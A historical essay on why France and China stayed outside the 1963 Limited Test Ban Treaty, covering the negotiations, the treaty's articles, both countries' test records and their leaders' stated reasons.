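# France, China and the 1963 Test Ban: What Happens When Capable States Stay Outside a Two-Power Agreement

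## The 1963 treaty and who was outside it

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as their radioactive debris stays inside the borders of the state that sets them off. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, about nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and more than a hundred other states signed later.

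France and the People's Republic of China refused to sign the treaty. France had exploded its first nuclear device in 1960 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China exploded its first in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed in Moscow, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Both were holdouts, meaning states able to do what a treaty forbids and unwilling to join it.

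### Tests, yield and fallout

An atmospheric test is a nuclear explosion in the open air. Crews have fired devices on the ground, on barges at sea, from towers, under balloons, from aircraft and on rockets (Renaud and Vray, 2025, *Radiological consequences of fallout from atmospheric tests of nuclear weapons*). Physicists measure an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima yielded about 15 kilotons. Its energy came from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds energy from the fusion of light nuclei and can reach megatons. The American "Bravo" test at Bikini atoll in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, and the largest explosion, a Soviet test in October 1961, yielded 50.

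Fission leaves behind dozens of radioactive products, which stick to particles in the air and come down as fallout. Some decay quickly, such as iodine-131, which loses half its activity in eight days. Strontium-90 and caesium-137 take about thirty years to lose half of theirs.

Where fallout lands depends on the height of the explosion. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), assumes that half of the strontium and caesium from a ground burst lands at the site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind, while all of it from an airburst disperses widely. UNSCEAR classes an explosion as an airburst if its height is at least 55 × Y^0.4 metres, where Y is the yield in kilotons. This is roughly 180 metres for a 20-kiloton bomb and 870 metres for a one-megaton bomb. Exploding bombs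 higher therefore keeps a government's own test site cleaner but sends more of the debris to other people.

Yield also matters, because a bigger explosion pushes its cloud higher. UNSCEAR estimates that the debris from a 20-kiloton Chinese airburst stayed in the lower atmosphere and that all the debris from China's three-megaton test of June 1967 reached the stratosphere.

An underground test takes place in a borehole or tunnel, where the rock holds in the debris except for occasional gas leaks, known as venting. It costs more than an open-air test, and most underground tests have had much lower yields.

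Governments test mainly to find out whether a new design works and what the explosion does to its surroundings. They also run safety trials to check that a weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion by accident. For a new nuclear power, finding out whether a design works matters most, especially when moving from fission bombs to thermonuclear ones. China went from a 20-kiloton device to a three-megaton bomb in six tests and under three years. France took longer, going from a 67-kiloton device in February 1960 to a 2.6-megaton one in August 1968.

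A test ban hinders a state starting a nuclear weapons program far more than one with a finished arsenal, and officials recognized this early. In March 1958, three analysts at the US State Department wrote that Moscow probably regarded a ban as a "relatively cheap way" of keeping a fourth country from getting the bomb. France later became the fourth country to get it.

### From the 1958 talks to the Moscow treaty

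*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the negotiations through declassified American documents. Pressure for a ban came from concern about fallout. The Bravo test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died, and protest against testing grew around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. Scientists from East and West then met in Geneva to assess whether a ban could be policed. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if Moscow and London did the same. The three governments opened negotiations in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing.

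The negotiators sought a comprehensive ban but could not agree on underground tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each visit. New American data then appeared to show that the Geneva scientists had underestimated the difficulty of telling explosions from earthquakes. The data were wrong because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the error did not emerge for several years.

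By the end of 1962 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had first asked for 20 and had come down to 8 or 10, and President Kennedy was ready to consider 5 or 6. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted at 2 or 3 and would not go higher. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

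France was never part of the suspension of tests and fired its first four devices while it lasted. The suspension collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Burr and Montford argue that the danger made both governments keener on a test ban, but Khrushchev kept rejecting anything short of a comprehensive ban until the late spring of 1963. They attribute his shift to a series of secret messages between the three leaders, followed by Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June.

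Leaving underground tests out of the ban broke the deadlock, because they were the only tests that seemed to require inspectors. Washington had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and under water in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Talks on that basis opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the negotiators initialled a text ten days later.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the treaty's original parties. Britain had its own bomb and had taken part in the test-ban negotiations since 1958, and its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pressed for a ban during both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations. France had belonged to the five-nation UN subcommittee that first discussed ending tests, in 1955, but neither France nor China took part in the Moscow talks.

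### What the treaty says

The English text, which the UK Government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964) reproduces, has a preamble and five articles.

Under Article I, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The words "or any other nuclear explosion" cover explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, because these were hard to tell from weapon tests. A second clause bans explosions in any other environment, which in practice means underground, if they cause radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. The clause sets no minimum amount of debris.

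The article's second paragraph requires each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" an explosion of the prohibited kind by anyone, anywhere in the world. This was the only provision that directly affected the countries outside the treaty, because after October 1963 no party could lawfully help France or China test in the atmosphere.

Article II gives the three founders, whom the text calls the Original Parties, a veto over amendments. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference on it. Adoption requires a majority of all parties, including all three founders. The amendment takes effect for every party once a majority, again including all three founders, has ratified it. Had France joined in 1963, an amendment it opposed could have bound it, while Britain alone could have blocked the same amendment.

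In 1988 six states, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the treaty to underground tests. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, which reprints a State Department account, records that the conference on the proposal met in January 1991 and that the United States made clear it would use its veto to block any such amendment.

Article III opens the treaty to all states at any time, but requires only the three founders to ratify it before it takes effect. The US Senate gave its consent on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, and the ban took effect on 10 October, when the three deposited their ratifications. France and China could not delay the treaty by staying out, but it did not bind them either, since a treaty creates no duties for a state that is not a party.

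Under Article IV the treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording is broad enough to cover a rival's tests, so an original party alarmed by the progress of a state outside the treaty could lawfully withdraw. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties, so each government had to watch the others with its own instruments.

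### Who had tested what

By the end of 1962, the last full year before the treaty, the United States had set off 213 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or under water, including the two attacks on Japan, and 89 underground. The Soviet Union had set off 219 in the atmosphere or under water and 2 underground, Britain 21 and 2, and France 4 and 2. China had not tested any. These counts come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), an updated table from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

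Only the Americans knew much about testing underground, the one method the treaty still allowed. France had carried out as many underground tests as the Soviet Union or Britain. Its greater problem was that it had done few tests of any kind, and all four of its atmospheric tests had been of fission devices of 67 kilotons or less. China would have had to start underground testing from nothing. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised that a newcomer could develop a bomb by testing underground, and so doubted that the treaty would prevent it.

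Most other states with any prospect of a bomb signed the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan, Sweden and West Germany are all on the London copy. The United Nations' *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere* (1963) lists "China" among the signatories at Washington, but this is the rival government in Taipei, not Beijing.

Paris and Beijing, which both regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy, carried out the tests below.

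| State | Period | Place | Environment | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | February 1960 – April 1961 | Reggane, Algerian Sahara | Atmosphere | 4 |
| France | 1961 – 1966 | In Ekker, Algerian Sahara | Underground | 13 |
| France | July 1966 – September 1974 | Mururoa and Fangataufa, French Polynesia | Atmosphere | 46 |
| France | 1975 – January 1996 | Mururoa and Fangataufa, French Polynesia | Underground | 147 |
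| China | October 1964 – October 1980 | Lop Nur, Xinjiang | Atmosphere | 23 |
| China | 1969 – 1978 | Lop Nur, Xinjiang | Underground | 4 |
| China | 1982 – July 1996 | Lop Nur, Xinjiang | Underground | 18 |

France conducted 210 nuclear tests and China 45. Of their 73 atmospheric tests, 69 came after the signing of the treaty. According to the French Senate, France's Defence Council decided on 27 July 1962 to build the Polynesian test centre, a year before the Moscow talks, so the French move to the Pacific was not a reaction to the treaty.

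Published counts of French atmospheric tests differ, mostly for reasons that can be traced. Burr and Montford put 50 in the South Pacific, but that is the total for all sites. The Senate and the SIPRI table both give four in Algeria and 46 in Polynesia. UNSCEAR lists only 41 in Polynesia. Ruff (2022) explains that the other five were safety trials, two of which produced a nuclear yield equal to about one ton of TNT. Comparing the lists of 46 and 41 tests year by year shows that one of the five took place in each of 1966, 1972 and 1973, and two in 1974. The table above includes these trials, and the sections that follow also use the total of 50.

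Ruff dates the last French atmospheric test to 24 August 1974. UNSCEAR lists a later test of 332 kilotons on 14 September, and Renaud and Vray also give that date.

UNSCEAR counts 22 Chinese atmospheric tests and SIPRI counts 23, because UNSCEAR omits a test in 1979. Makhijani and Ruff (2022), in *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing*, also count 23. Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* lists the same 23 above ground but a total of 47, so the disagreement there is over the number of underground tests. In an older American tally, the Nuclear Weapons Databook Project found only 48 French atmospheric tests. The project blamed the uncertainty on the French government, which did not routinely announce them all.

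## Why France refused

French President Charles de Gaulle announced the refusal at a press conference on 29 July 1963, four days after the negotiators in Moscow initialled the treaty. Kennedy had asked him to keep the French position open while the two governments examined the problem, in *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*. Time magazine quoted several of de Gaulle's answers to the press in *Cold War*. On 7 October the French Foreign Ministry made the same case at greater length in a circular to its embassies on how to reply to critics. The digital archive CVCE reproduces the circular in *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (2014).

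### De Gaulle's arguments

The ministry wrote in the circular that de Gaulle was content for the three powers to stop testing in certain environments. France would not join them because the agreement was not a real disarmament measure. It destroyed no weapons, limited none and placed none under inspection. The nuclear states could keep improving their weapons through underground tests and adding to their stocks, and the Americans already admitted to having "tens of thousands" of warheads. Kennedy had also said he would keep the test range at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, ready in case the United States needed to resume atmospheric tests.

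The ministry also argued that the treaty's plainest effect was to "crystallise" the American and Soviet arsenals at their existing level. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that both could keep growing. The argument is stronger as one about rank, since the treaty banned the easiest way of testing after the two countries had finished most of their tests and before France had got far with its own. De Gaulle had made a similar point at a press conference on 11 April 1961, while the American and Soviet suspension of tests was still in force. In the text CVCE reproduces as *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle* (2012), he said that the two sides no longer needed tests, because they had already built enough to destroy the world and were now competing over the means of delivery.

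De Gaulle was also unimpressed by the number of countries signing. Many had agreed, he said, because they had no means of testing anyway: "It's a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel." Time printed the remark in *France*, an article on his five-day speaking tour of the eastern Rhône valley. The article doesn't give the day or town, but it cites an opinion poll from August 1963, so he must have made the remark after the signing in Moscow. The comparison was fair to most of the early signatories, but less so to the few with some prospect of a bomb, such as India and Sweden. On the eve of the ceremony, 28 governments without nuclear weapons had agreed to sign, and Time thought only a handful would ever be able to build them.

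De Gaulle's main argument was about security. On 29 July 1963 he said the treaty would not divert France from acquiring the "means of immeasurable destruction" that the other powers had. He argued that if France gave up its own force, its security and independence would no longer be its own. In 1961 he had said that as long as others had the means to annihilate France, it must have the means to defend itself.

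De Gaulle was not proposing to leave the Western alliance, and he told the press that France would stand with the United States in a war. But he doubted that the United States would take the same risks for France. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Garret Martin's Interview* (2018), the historian Garret Martin explains that while Soviet missiles could not reach America, the United States could credibly threaten to answer an invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons. Once they could, an American president would have to risk New York to defend Munich. In the early 1960s the United States also moved from massive retaliation, which promised an immediate nuclear response to any invasion, to flexible response, which relied more on conventional forces at the start. Many Europeans saw this as a retreat from the American guarantee.

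The French answer was the force de frappe, an independent nuclear striking force. It would be far smaller than the Soviet arsenal, but de Gaulle thought it needed only to do enough damage to deter Moscow. In his doctoral thesis, *Untying the Gaullian Knot*, Martin adds that the force could also push the United States into acting before it was too late. American officials, however, thought that small national forces were expensive, obsolete and too weak to guarantee anyone's safety.

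De Gaulle also made a counter-proposal that the four nuclear powers meet to discuss practical measures, such as dismantling the systems that deliver nuclear weapons. According to the ministry's circular, stocks of warheads had grown too large for anyone to hope to control, so disarmament should begin with the vehicles that carried them. Governments should also convert substantial amounts of their fissile material to peaceful uses, and inspectors should be able to check each stage.

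According to Time, de Gaulle knew that his proposal had virtually no chance. But the French delegate Jules Moch had put the idea to the United Nations in October 1959, before France had tested a bomb, so de Gaulle had not invented it to excuse his refusal. The terms still suited France. The superpowers would have had to give up large fleets of bombers and missiles and accept far more inspection than Khrushchev had just refused for underground tests, while France had very little to dismantle.

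The French case was weakest on fallout, the harm that had started the campaign for a ban. De Gaulle asked in 1961 why three French tests should be more dangerous than the 120 or more that the others had carried out, and why only France had to face such an outcry. In 1963 the ministry similarly argued that the French explosions would be modest next to the Soviet one of 50 megatons, that the Pacific site was isolated, and that the British had tested at Maralinga, about 100 kilometres from an Australian town. France was right that it had added little to the world's fallout so far, but that was because its programme had barely started, and earlier tests by other states did not make new French ones harmless.

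### The weapons France still had to test

The bomb programme began before de Gaulle's presidency. According to *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*, an undated account apparently from the French government, the prime minister Félix Gaillard decided in early 1958 to build a plutonium bomb and test it in 1960. De Gaulle returned to power that summer and kept to the schedule. France exploded the device at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960.

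De Gaulle brought the programme into the open and built his foreign policy on it. Meltz (2022), in *Tristes secrets*, connects this with two American refusals. The McMahon Act of 1946 stopped Washington from sharing its nuclear secrets, and in 1958 the Americans politely turned down a French suggestion that the United States, Britain and France manage nuclear matters together.

The French government planned three kinds of weapon. Engineers had developed fission bombs for the Mirage IV, a supersonic bomber, from the devices they tested at Reggane. The government also wanted ballistic missiles for nuclear submarines. It needed a medium-yield weapon for the interim, because the Mirage IV might lose its value as a deterrent before the submarines were ready. *The Major Decisions* describes the design work on the missiles and the medium-yield weapon as very advanced but still in need of testing.

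The French atomic energy commission, which designed the weapons, gives the same explanation in its history. It says continuous testing was indispensable as France moved from fission weapons to boosted ones, in which a little fusion fuel raises the yield, and then to thermonuclear weapons (CEA, 2025).

### From Algeria to Polynesia

After its last test at Reggane, on 25 April 1961, France moved its tests into tunnels under the Hoggar mountains at In Ekker. By then it was losing the war in Algeria. The Évian Accords of 1962, which ended the war, gave France a five-year lease on its Saharan sites. Martin says a secret annex gave France permission to go on testing. France carried out eleven of its thirteen underground tests in Algeria after the country became independent, knowing that it would have to leave by 1967.

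The search for another site had begun before Évian. The government considered Corsica but gave up in May 1960, after news of the plan leaked and the island's elected politicians organised against it. According to Meltz, General Thiry, head of the joint command for special weapons, picked French Polynesia almost alone in early 1962. The United States and Britain had already tested in the Pacific, which made the choice easier to defend, and the French state wanted to strengthen its presence there. The Defence Council approved the site that July without warning the islanders. Meltz thinks the Corsican case shows how differently Paris treated people in a distant territory.

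The historian Jean-Marc Regnault dates the idea earlier, suggesting that French leaders had Polynesia in mind from 1957 and that the Sahara was only ever a temporary solution. The decision that year to build an international airport on Tahiti seemed to support this. But Meltz, whose account is better documented, found that officials wanted the airport for tourism, for air routes and to defend French sovereignty in the region, and that the defence ministry was not included in the correspondence.

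### What signing would have cost

From April 1961 to July 1966 France tested only underground, so its practice already matched the treaty's main rule. Signing in August 1963 would not have disrupted its testing that year or the next. The Foreign Ministry told its embassies that the Pacific range would not be usable for several years.

Signing would have hurt the French weapons program later. Workers began building the Polynesian range in 1963, and the treaty would have ruled out the open-air tests that the government had planned there. After 1967 France would have had no test site unless it started again with underground shafts, either on the same atolls or elsewhere. That would have delayed the submarine missiles and the medium-yield weapon, opening the gap in the deterrent that the planners were trying to avoid.

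The hydrogen bomb made underground testing harder, because a larger explosion needs more rock above it to hold in the debris, and France was moving from tens of kilotons to megatons. Canopus, its 2.6-megaton test of August 1968, was nearly forty times as powerful as the first Reggane device. A crew could hang a bomb of that size under a balloon instead of digging. The military could also test a complete weapon in the open air, as it did in August 1973 when a Mirage III dropped an AN 52 bomb off Mururoa. France carried out 31 tests under de Gaulle, 17 in Algeria and 14 in Polynesia, and all the Polynesian tests were in the atmosphere.

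France drilled shafts into the Polynesian atolls from 1975, and CEA describes the underground tests there as especially productive because they gave good measurements and, unlike open-air tests, did not depend on the weather. France could probably have drilled earlier if it had accepted the cost and delay. Signing the treaty would therefore have set the French programme back, perhaps by several years, but not ended it.

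France could also have signed in 1963 and withdrawn when its test site was ready. But the withdrawal clause would have required it to claim "extraordinary events" when the only change was the opening of that site. Withdrawing in 1966 from a treaty with more than a hundred signatories would also have looked worse than never signing it.

### Which reasons the documents support

De Gaulle's refusal to sign the treaty makes sense only because France meant to test in the atmosphere. A government with no plans to test could have signed, criticised the treaty for doing too little and gone on asking for real disarmament. De Gaulle called the treaty so innocuous that it could not inconvenience anybody, least of all France, but if he had believed that, he would have had little reason to refuse it.

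In July 1961 the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told his ambassador in Washington that France could not consider stopping its tests unless existing stocks were converted to peaceful uses, according to CVCE. In February 1962 de Gaulle told Macmillan that France intended to continue its own tests. According to CVCE's summary of his reply in *Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand*, he also approved of Britain lending Christmas Island to the Americans for a new series of tests, because he thought the West must not fall behind. He therefore did not object to atmospheric testing as such.

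Martin also puts the need for more tests first among the reasons for the refusal. The government was fairly open about this reason. The ministry wrote in the October circular that France had a duty to possess the modern weapons that other countries had and was firmly resolved to get them. It also said that the Americans and Russians could stop atmospheric testing without endangering their security, which implied that France could not.

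The ministry played down the scale of its plans, telling its diplomats that the number of Pacific tests would be limited and that the programme was at most comparable to Britain's. France went on to carry out more than twice as many atmospheric tests in the Pacific as Britain had carried out anywhere. The ministry also promised the most careful precautions against fallout, but Meltz found that, starting with the first shot on 2 July 1966, the commanders of the test centre concealed their failure to control it.

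The programme was not France's only reason for refusing. Martin writes that the French government feared the two superpowers would get used to settling the world's affairs without consulting anyone else. On 29 July de Gaulle also attacked a proposed non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and said that France would not accept an arrangement made "above her head". He hoped to win over West Germany, whose government was angry that East Germany had been able to sign the test ban as if it were a recognised state. In June he had withdrawn France's Atlantic fleet from NATO command, and Martin sees that step and the refusal to sign as part of the same effort to show that France was a great power.

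These political aims were hard to separate from the tests, because de Gaulle wanted the bomb largely for the sake of independence. The need for tests better explains his refusal in 1963, since signing would have delayed the force de frappe. The objection to superpower agreements outlasted the need for atmospheric tests. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and still did not sign, although the treaty would no longer have hindered its programme.

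## Why China refused

The Chinese government announced its refusal on 31 July 1963, two days after de Gaulle's press conference and in much rougher language. It called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said it was unthinkable for China to take part. Like France, it offered its own disarmament plan. But China had not yet exploded a bomb, and it aimed most of its anger at its ally, the Soviet Union.

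### The statement of 31 July

Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963) quotes the statement at length. The magazine came from the rival government in Taipei and was hostile to Beijing, but American monitors of Chinese broadcasts recorded the same phrases.

The Chinese government had two main objections. It argued that by separating an end to testing from a ban on nuclear weapons, the treaty made it legal for the three nuclear powers to go on making, stockpiling and using them. It also accused the three of trying to consolidate a nuclear monopoly and restrain the countries they threatened.

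The first objection overstates what the treaty did, since the treaty neither permits nor forbids making or using weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reports that the Soviet government made this point in a reply on 20 August. The reply said that nothing had changed, because the Americans had been free to test underground and add to their stocks before the treaty.

On 2 August the premier, Zhou Enlai, sent the Chinese counter-proposal to the world's heads of government, in a letter printed by Peking Review (1963), the government's English-language weekly. It asked every country, nuclear or not, to promise not to use, export, import, manufacture, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. Governments would destroy all existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and close the establishments that researched, tested and made them. A conference of all heads of government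 would discuss the plan, beginning with four measures:

- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil, and bring home all nuclear weapons and delivery systems kept abroad
- set up nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and the Asian and Pacific region, the last to include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan
- stop all exports and imports of nuclear weapons and of the technical data for making them
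- end all nuclear tests, including underground ones

These demands would have required far more of the superpowers than of China. The United States would have had to give up its bases in Japan, South Korea and Western Europe, while China had no nuclear weapons to destroy. The Pacific zone included the home territory of both superpowers, so even this early measure would have largely disarmed them. Only the fourth measure would have constrained China much, because it would have stopped its first nuclear test, then fourteen months away.

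American officials called the plan "sweeping and unrealistic", and on 3 August the Soviet government dismissed it as propaganda. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) reports both responses and interprets the call for a summit as a sign of how much Beijing feared being alone in opposing a popular treaty. North Korea, North Vietnam and Albania took China's side, but the other Soviet allies promptly said they would sign.

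### The quarrel with Moscow

The treaty came when relations between China and the Soviet Union were at their worst point so far. A Chinese party delegation arrived in Moscow on 5 July to try to settle the two parties' differences and left after the talks failed on 20 July. American and British negotiators had started work on the treaty in Moscow on 15 July.

On 15 August the Chinese government made public an older grievance against the Soviet Union. It said the two countries had signed an agreement on new technology for national defence on 15 October 1957, and that the Soviet government had torn it up on 20 June 1959, refusing to supply a sample atomic bomb or the data for making one. The Chinese called this a gift for Khrushchev to take to his talks with Eisenhower that September.

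Two years later Walter Clemens, a political scientist at MIT, examined these claims in *Moscow and Arms Control* (1965). He accepted that 1959 was a turning point but doubted the details. The agreement was dated three days before a large Chinese scientific delegation reached Moscow, and the Chinese never said exactly what the Soviet side had promised. The refusal might have broken the spirit of the agreement but not its letter. Soviet officials didn't specifically deny the account. They admitted refusing to hand over sample bombs and accused Beijing of publishing secrets and distorting them.

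Clemens argued that Khrushchev would have promised so much because he needed Chinese support at a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, where Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, backed the formula that placed the Soviet Union at the head of the socialist camp.

Later archival research supports the Chinese account on the main point. According to Shen and Xia's *Between aid and restriction*, Khrushchev promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, then withdrew the promise in June 1959. They trace this reversal to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by the Taipei government and Soviet leaders feared that China would drag them into a war. By August 1960 Moscow had recalled all its specialists from the Chinese weapons programme. Shen and Xia nevertheless conclude that Soviet aid laid the programme's foundation.

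The Chinese government insisted that in June 1959 there had been "not yet the slightest sign" of a test-ban treaty, but the Geneva talks on one were by then nearly eight months old. The correct dates would have helped Beijing's case more, because they suggest that Moscow was already weighing its help to China against its talks with the West. In January 1964, *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, by the Indian foreign ministry official S. Sinha, listed three reasons for the breakdown. The first was the Soviet talks with Washington on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The others were that the socialist camp already gave China nuclear protection and that a bomb would burden a poor economy.

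The Chinese also worried that Moscow would make promises for them. Sinha writes that while the Soviet government was considering the draft treaty, Beijing sent it a series of memoranda warning it not to "act for China" by promising that China would not make nuclear weapons. Beijing would not tolerate any Soviet–American treaty that aimed to take away China's right to make them.

The treaty did not bind China, but it banned the Soviet Union from helping others to test in the atmosphere, which limited any new Soviet aid to China's nuclear programme.

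Chinese editors drew their best material from earlier Soviet statements. In August 1962 the Soviet delegate at Geneva, Vasily Kuznetsov, had rejected a partial ban because it would legalise underground tests and give the West a one-sided military advantage. Khrushchev had made similar remarks in September 1961. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, added that even after agreeing to the Moscow talks, the Soviet government had formally told Beijing that the Western position could not be the basis for an agreement. This is plausible, since American documents also date Khrushchev's change of mind to late spring 1963. The Soviet government replied that science moved quickly and that what had been unacceptable yesterday might be most useful today.

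In *A Reply to Peking*, issued on 21 September 1963, the Soviet Government recalled that Mao had signed a manifesto in November 1957 calling for an immediate end to nuclear testing as a "first step". That undercut China's complaint that the treaty separated testing from disarmament. But the manifesto made no exception for underground tests, which the treaty allowed.

The Soviet government also quoted Mao as saying in September 1958 that China did not need to produce such expensive weapons when the Soviet Union had them, and asked what had changed since. One obvious answer was that in 1958 China still expected a sample bomb from the Soviet Union.

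### The charge of monopoly

Chinese leaders made the same case in private. On 12 August 1963 Zhou and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, met the departing Pakistani ambassador, Raza. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), Chen said that China could not sign "because this treaty is targeted against us". He argued that making underground tests legitimate would give the United States and the Soviet Union a nuclear and political monopoly. He also feared that the Americans might give nuclear weapons to India, which had fought a border war with China the year before.

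Chen hoped that Pakistan would not sign, but if it had to, he wanted it to attach conditions. Raza replied that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties. His government would sign and declare that the treaty would become worthless unless governments moved quickly to ban underground tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, and eventually destroyed all such weapons. Chen called this "rather good". Although Pakistan shared China's fear of India, it signed rather than stay out to please Beijing.

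Chen urged Pakistan to press for a ban on nuclear proliferation while his own government was building a bomb. This was consistent only if he meant a ban on transferring weapons between states, which the Chinese proposal of 31 July also included. The Soviet Union had refused to give China a bomb, so China had less to lose from such a ban than India or West Germany, which Beijing thought might receive American weapons.

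Zhou complained that Kennedy had said three times since the signing that the treaty did not affect the making, stockpiling or use of nuclear weapons. But Zhou did not think Moscow had abandoned China altogether. He said the Sino-Soviet alliance would come into effect if the United States attacked, whatever Khrushchev wanted. His confidence weakens the claim that China needed a bomb because it had lost its ally, but it does not remove the worry that an ally with a nuclear monopoly could decide how far to protect China.

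The US State Department denied any collusion. A spokesman said on 15 August that the United States opposed the spread of atomic weapons but had no specific agreement with Moscow about it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The treaty's text contained no such agreement, but American officials had explored joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, so Beijing's suspicion had some basis.

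Soviet officials also barely hid their preference that China not build a bomb. In August they said that a Chinese force of two or three bombs would exhaust the economy without protecting the country. In September they argued that more nuclear weapons in the socialist camp would lead to more in the capitalist one, most obviously in West Germany and Japan. They conceded, however, that the decision to build a bomb was China's own.

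Both founding superpowers therefore did want China to remain without nuclear weapons. The claim that the treaty was a device for preserving a monopoly is harder to support, because the treaty still allowed underground tests. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee found that neither geology nor cost would keep a newcomer from carrying out such tests, according to the National Security Archive (2013). But the committee was considering small devices, and China developed its thermonuclear designs through atmospheric tests, so signing would have made that work slower and harder.

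Beijing refused to sign on 31 July 1963, and it gained another reason to stay out when the Taipei government joined the treaty on 23 August. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) records that a week later the editors of the *People's Daily* called signing a "two Chinas" trap, because Beijing would have appeared to accept that there were two legitimate Chinese governments. The Soviet government replied that it had not invited Taipei, did not recognise its signature and had warned Washington of this during the negotiations. It blamed Beijing for leaving Taipei the opening.

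### The first test and the later appeals

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), published the same day, repeated that the treaty was a fraud and argued that events had proved China right. It said the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing, sent nuclear submarines to Japanese ports and planned to share nuclear weapons with West Germany through a multilateral NATO force. China said it aimed to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually eliminate the weapons, and that it would not have needed a bomb if the nuclear powers had accepted a complete prohibition.

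The government also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It again proposed a world summit, now with a more modest first step. The nuclear powers, which now included China, and the states about to become nuclear powers would agree not to use the weapons against one another, countries without them or nuclear-free zones.

Governments that hoped China's successful test would make it more willing to join were soon disappointed. The US State Department said on 27 October that it would be "all right" to invite China to the Geneva disarmament conference if the other members wished. On 22 November the *People's Daily* wrote that China would not join a test-ban treaty, even one that covered underground tests. In 1963 Beijing had attacked the Moscow treaty for leaving those tests out and had listed an end to all testing among the first measures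 it proposed.

China again refused to join the test ban in June 1966. The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966) reports that the American ambassador had asked, in connection with the Moscow treaty, whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This was close to what China had been asking of the nuclear powers since 1964. The editors of the *People's Daily* called the offer a fraud to induce China to sign, and said that China would not take part in the treaty "under any circumstance", or in any disarmament conference. China was then a year away from its first three-megaton explosion. Giving up atmospheric tests in exchange for the promise would have interrupted the programme at its most important stage.

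By the 1970s, appeals to China were more about fallout than about joining the treaty. When Washington complained in 1976 about fallout from a Chinese test, Beijing replied that the United States had "no credentials" to object. This was fair as a comment on the American record, since the United States had carried out far more atmospheric tests than China. But Beijing was answering a complaint about new fallout by pointing to fallout from another country's earlier tests, as de Gaulle had done in 1961.

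### Principle, propaganda or cover

The Chinese foreign ministry still presents the 1963 proposal as a matter of principle. *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, on the ministry's website, describes the October 1964 statement as reaffirming a "consistent stand". This claim has some support. China repeated its call for a world summit after it had the bomb, and again in August 1971, according to The Nanjinger, an English-language magazine. Its no-first-use promise was a real commitment that neither superpower had made, although no one could verify it.

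The principle did not extend to giving up tests, though. China's own 1963 plan would have ended them at an early stage, but by November 1964 its party newspaper was ruling out even a ban on all tests. Beijing could argue that its plan joined a test ban to the withdrawal of foreign bases and weapons, and that a test ban alone would have left the American threat in place. This position is coherent, but it made Chinese restraint depend on conditions that Washington was certain to reject.

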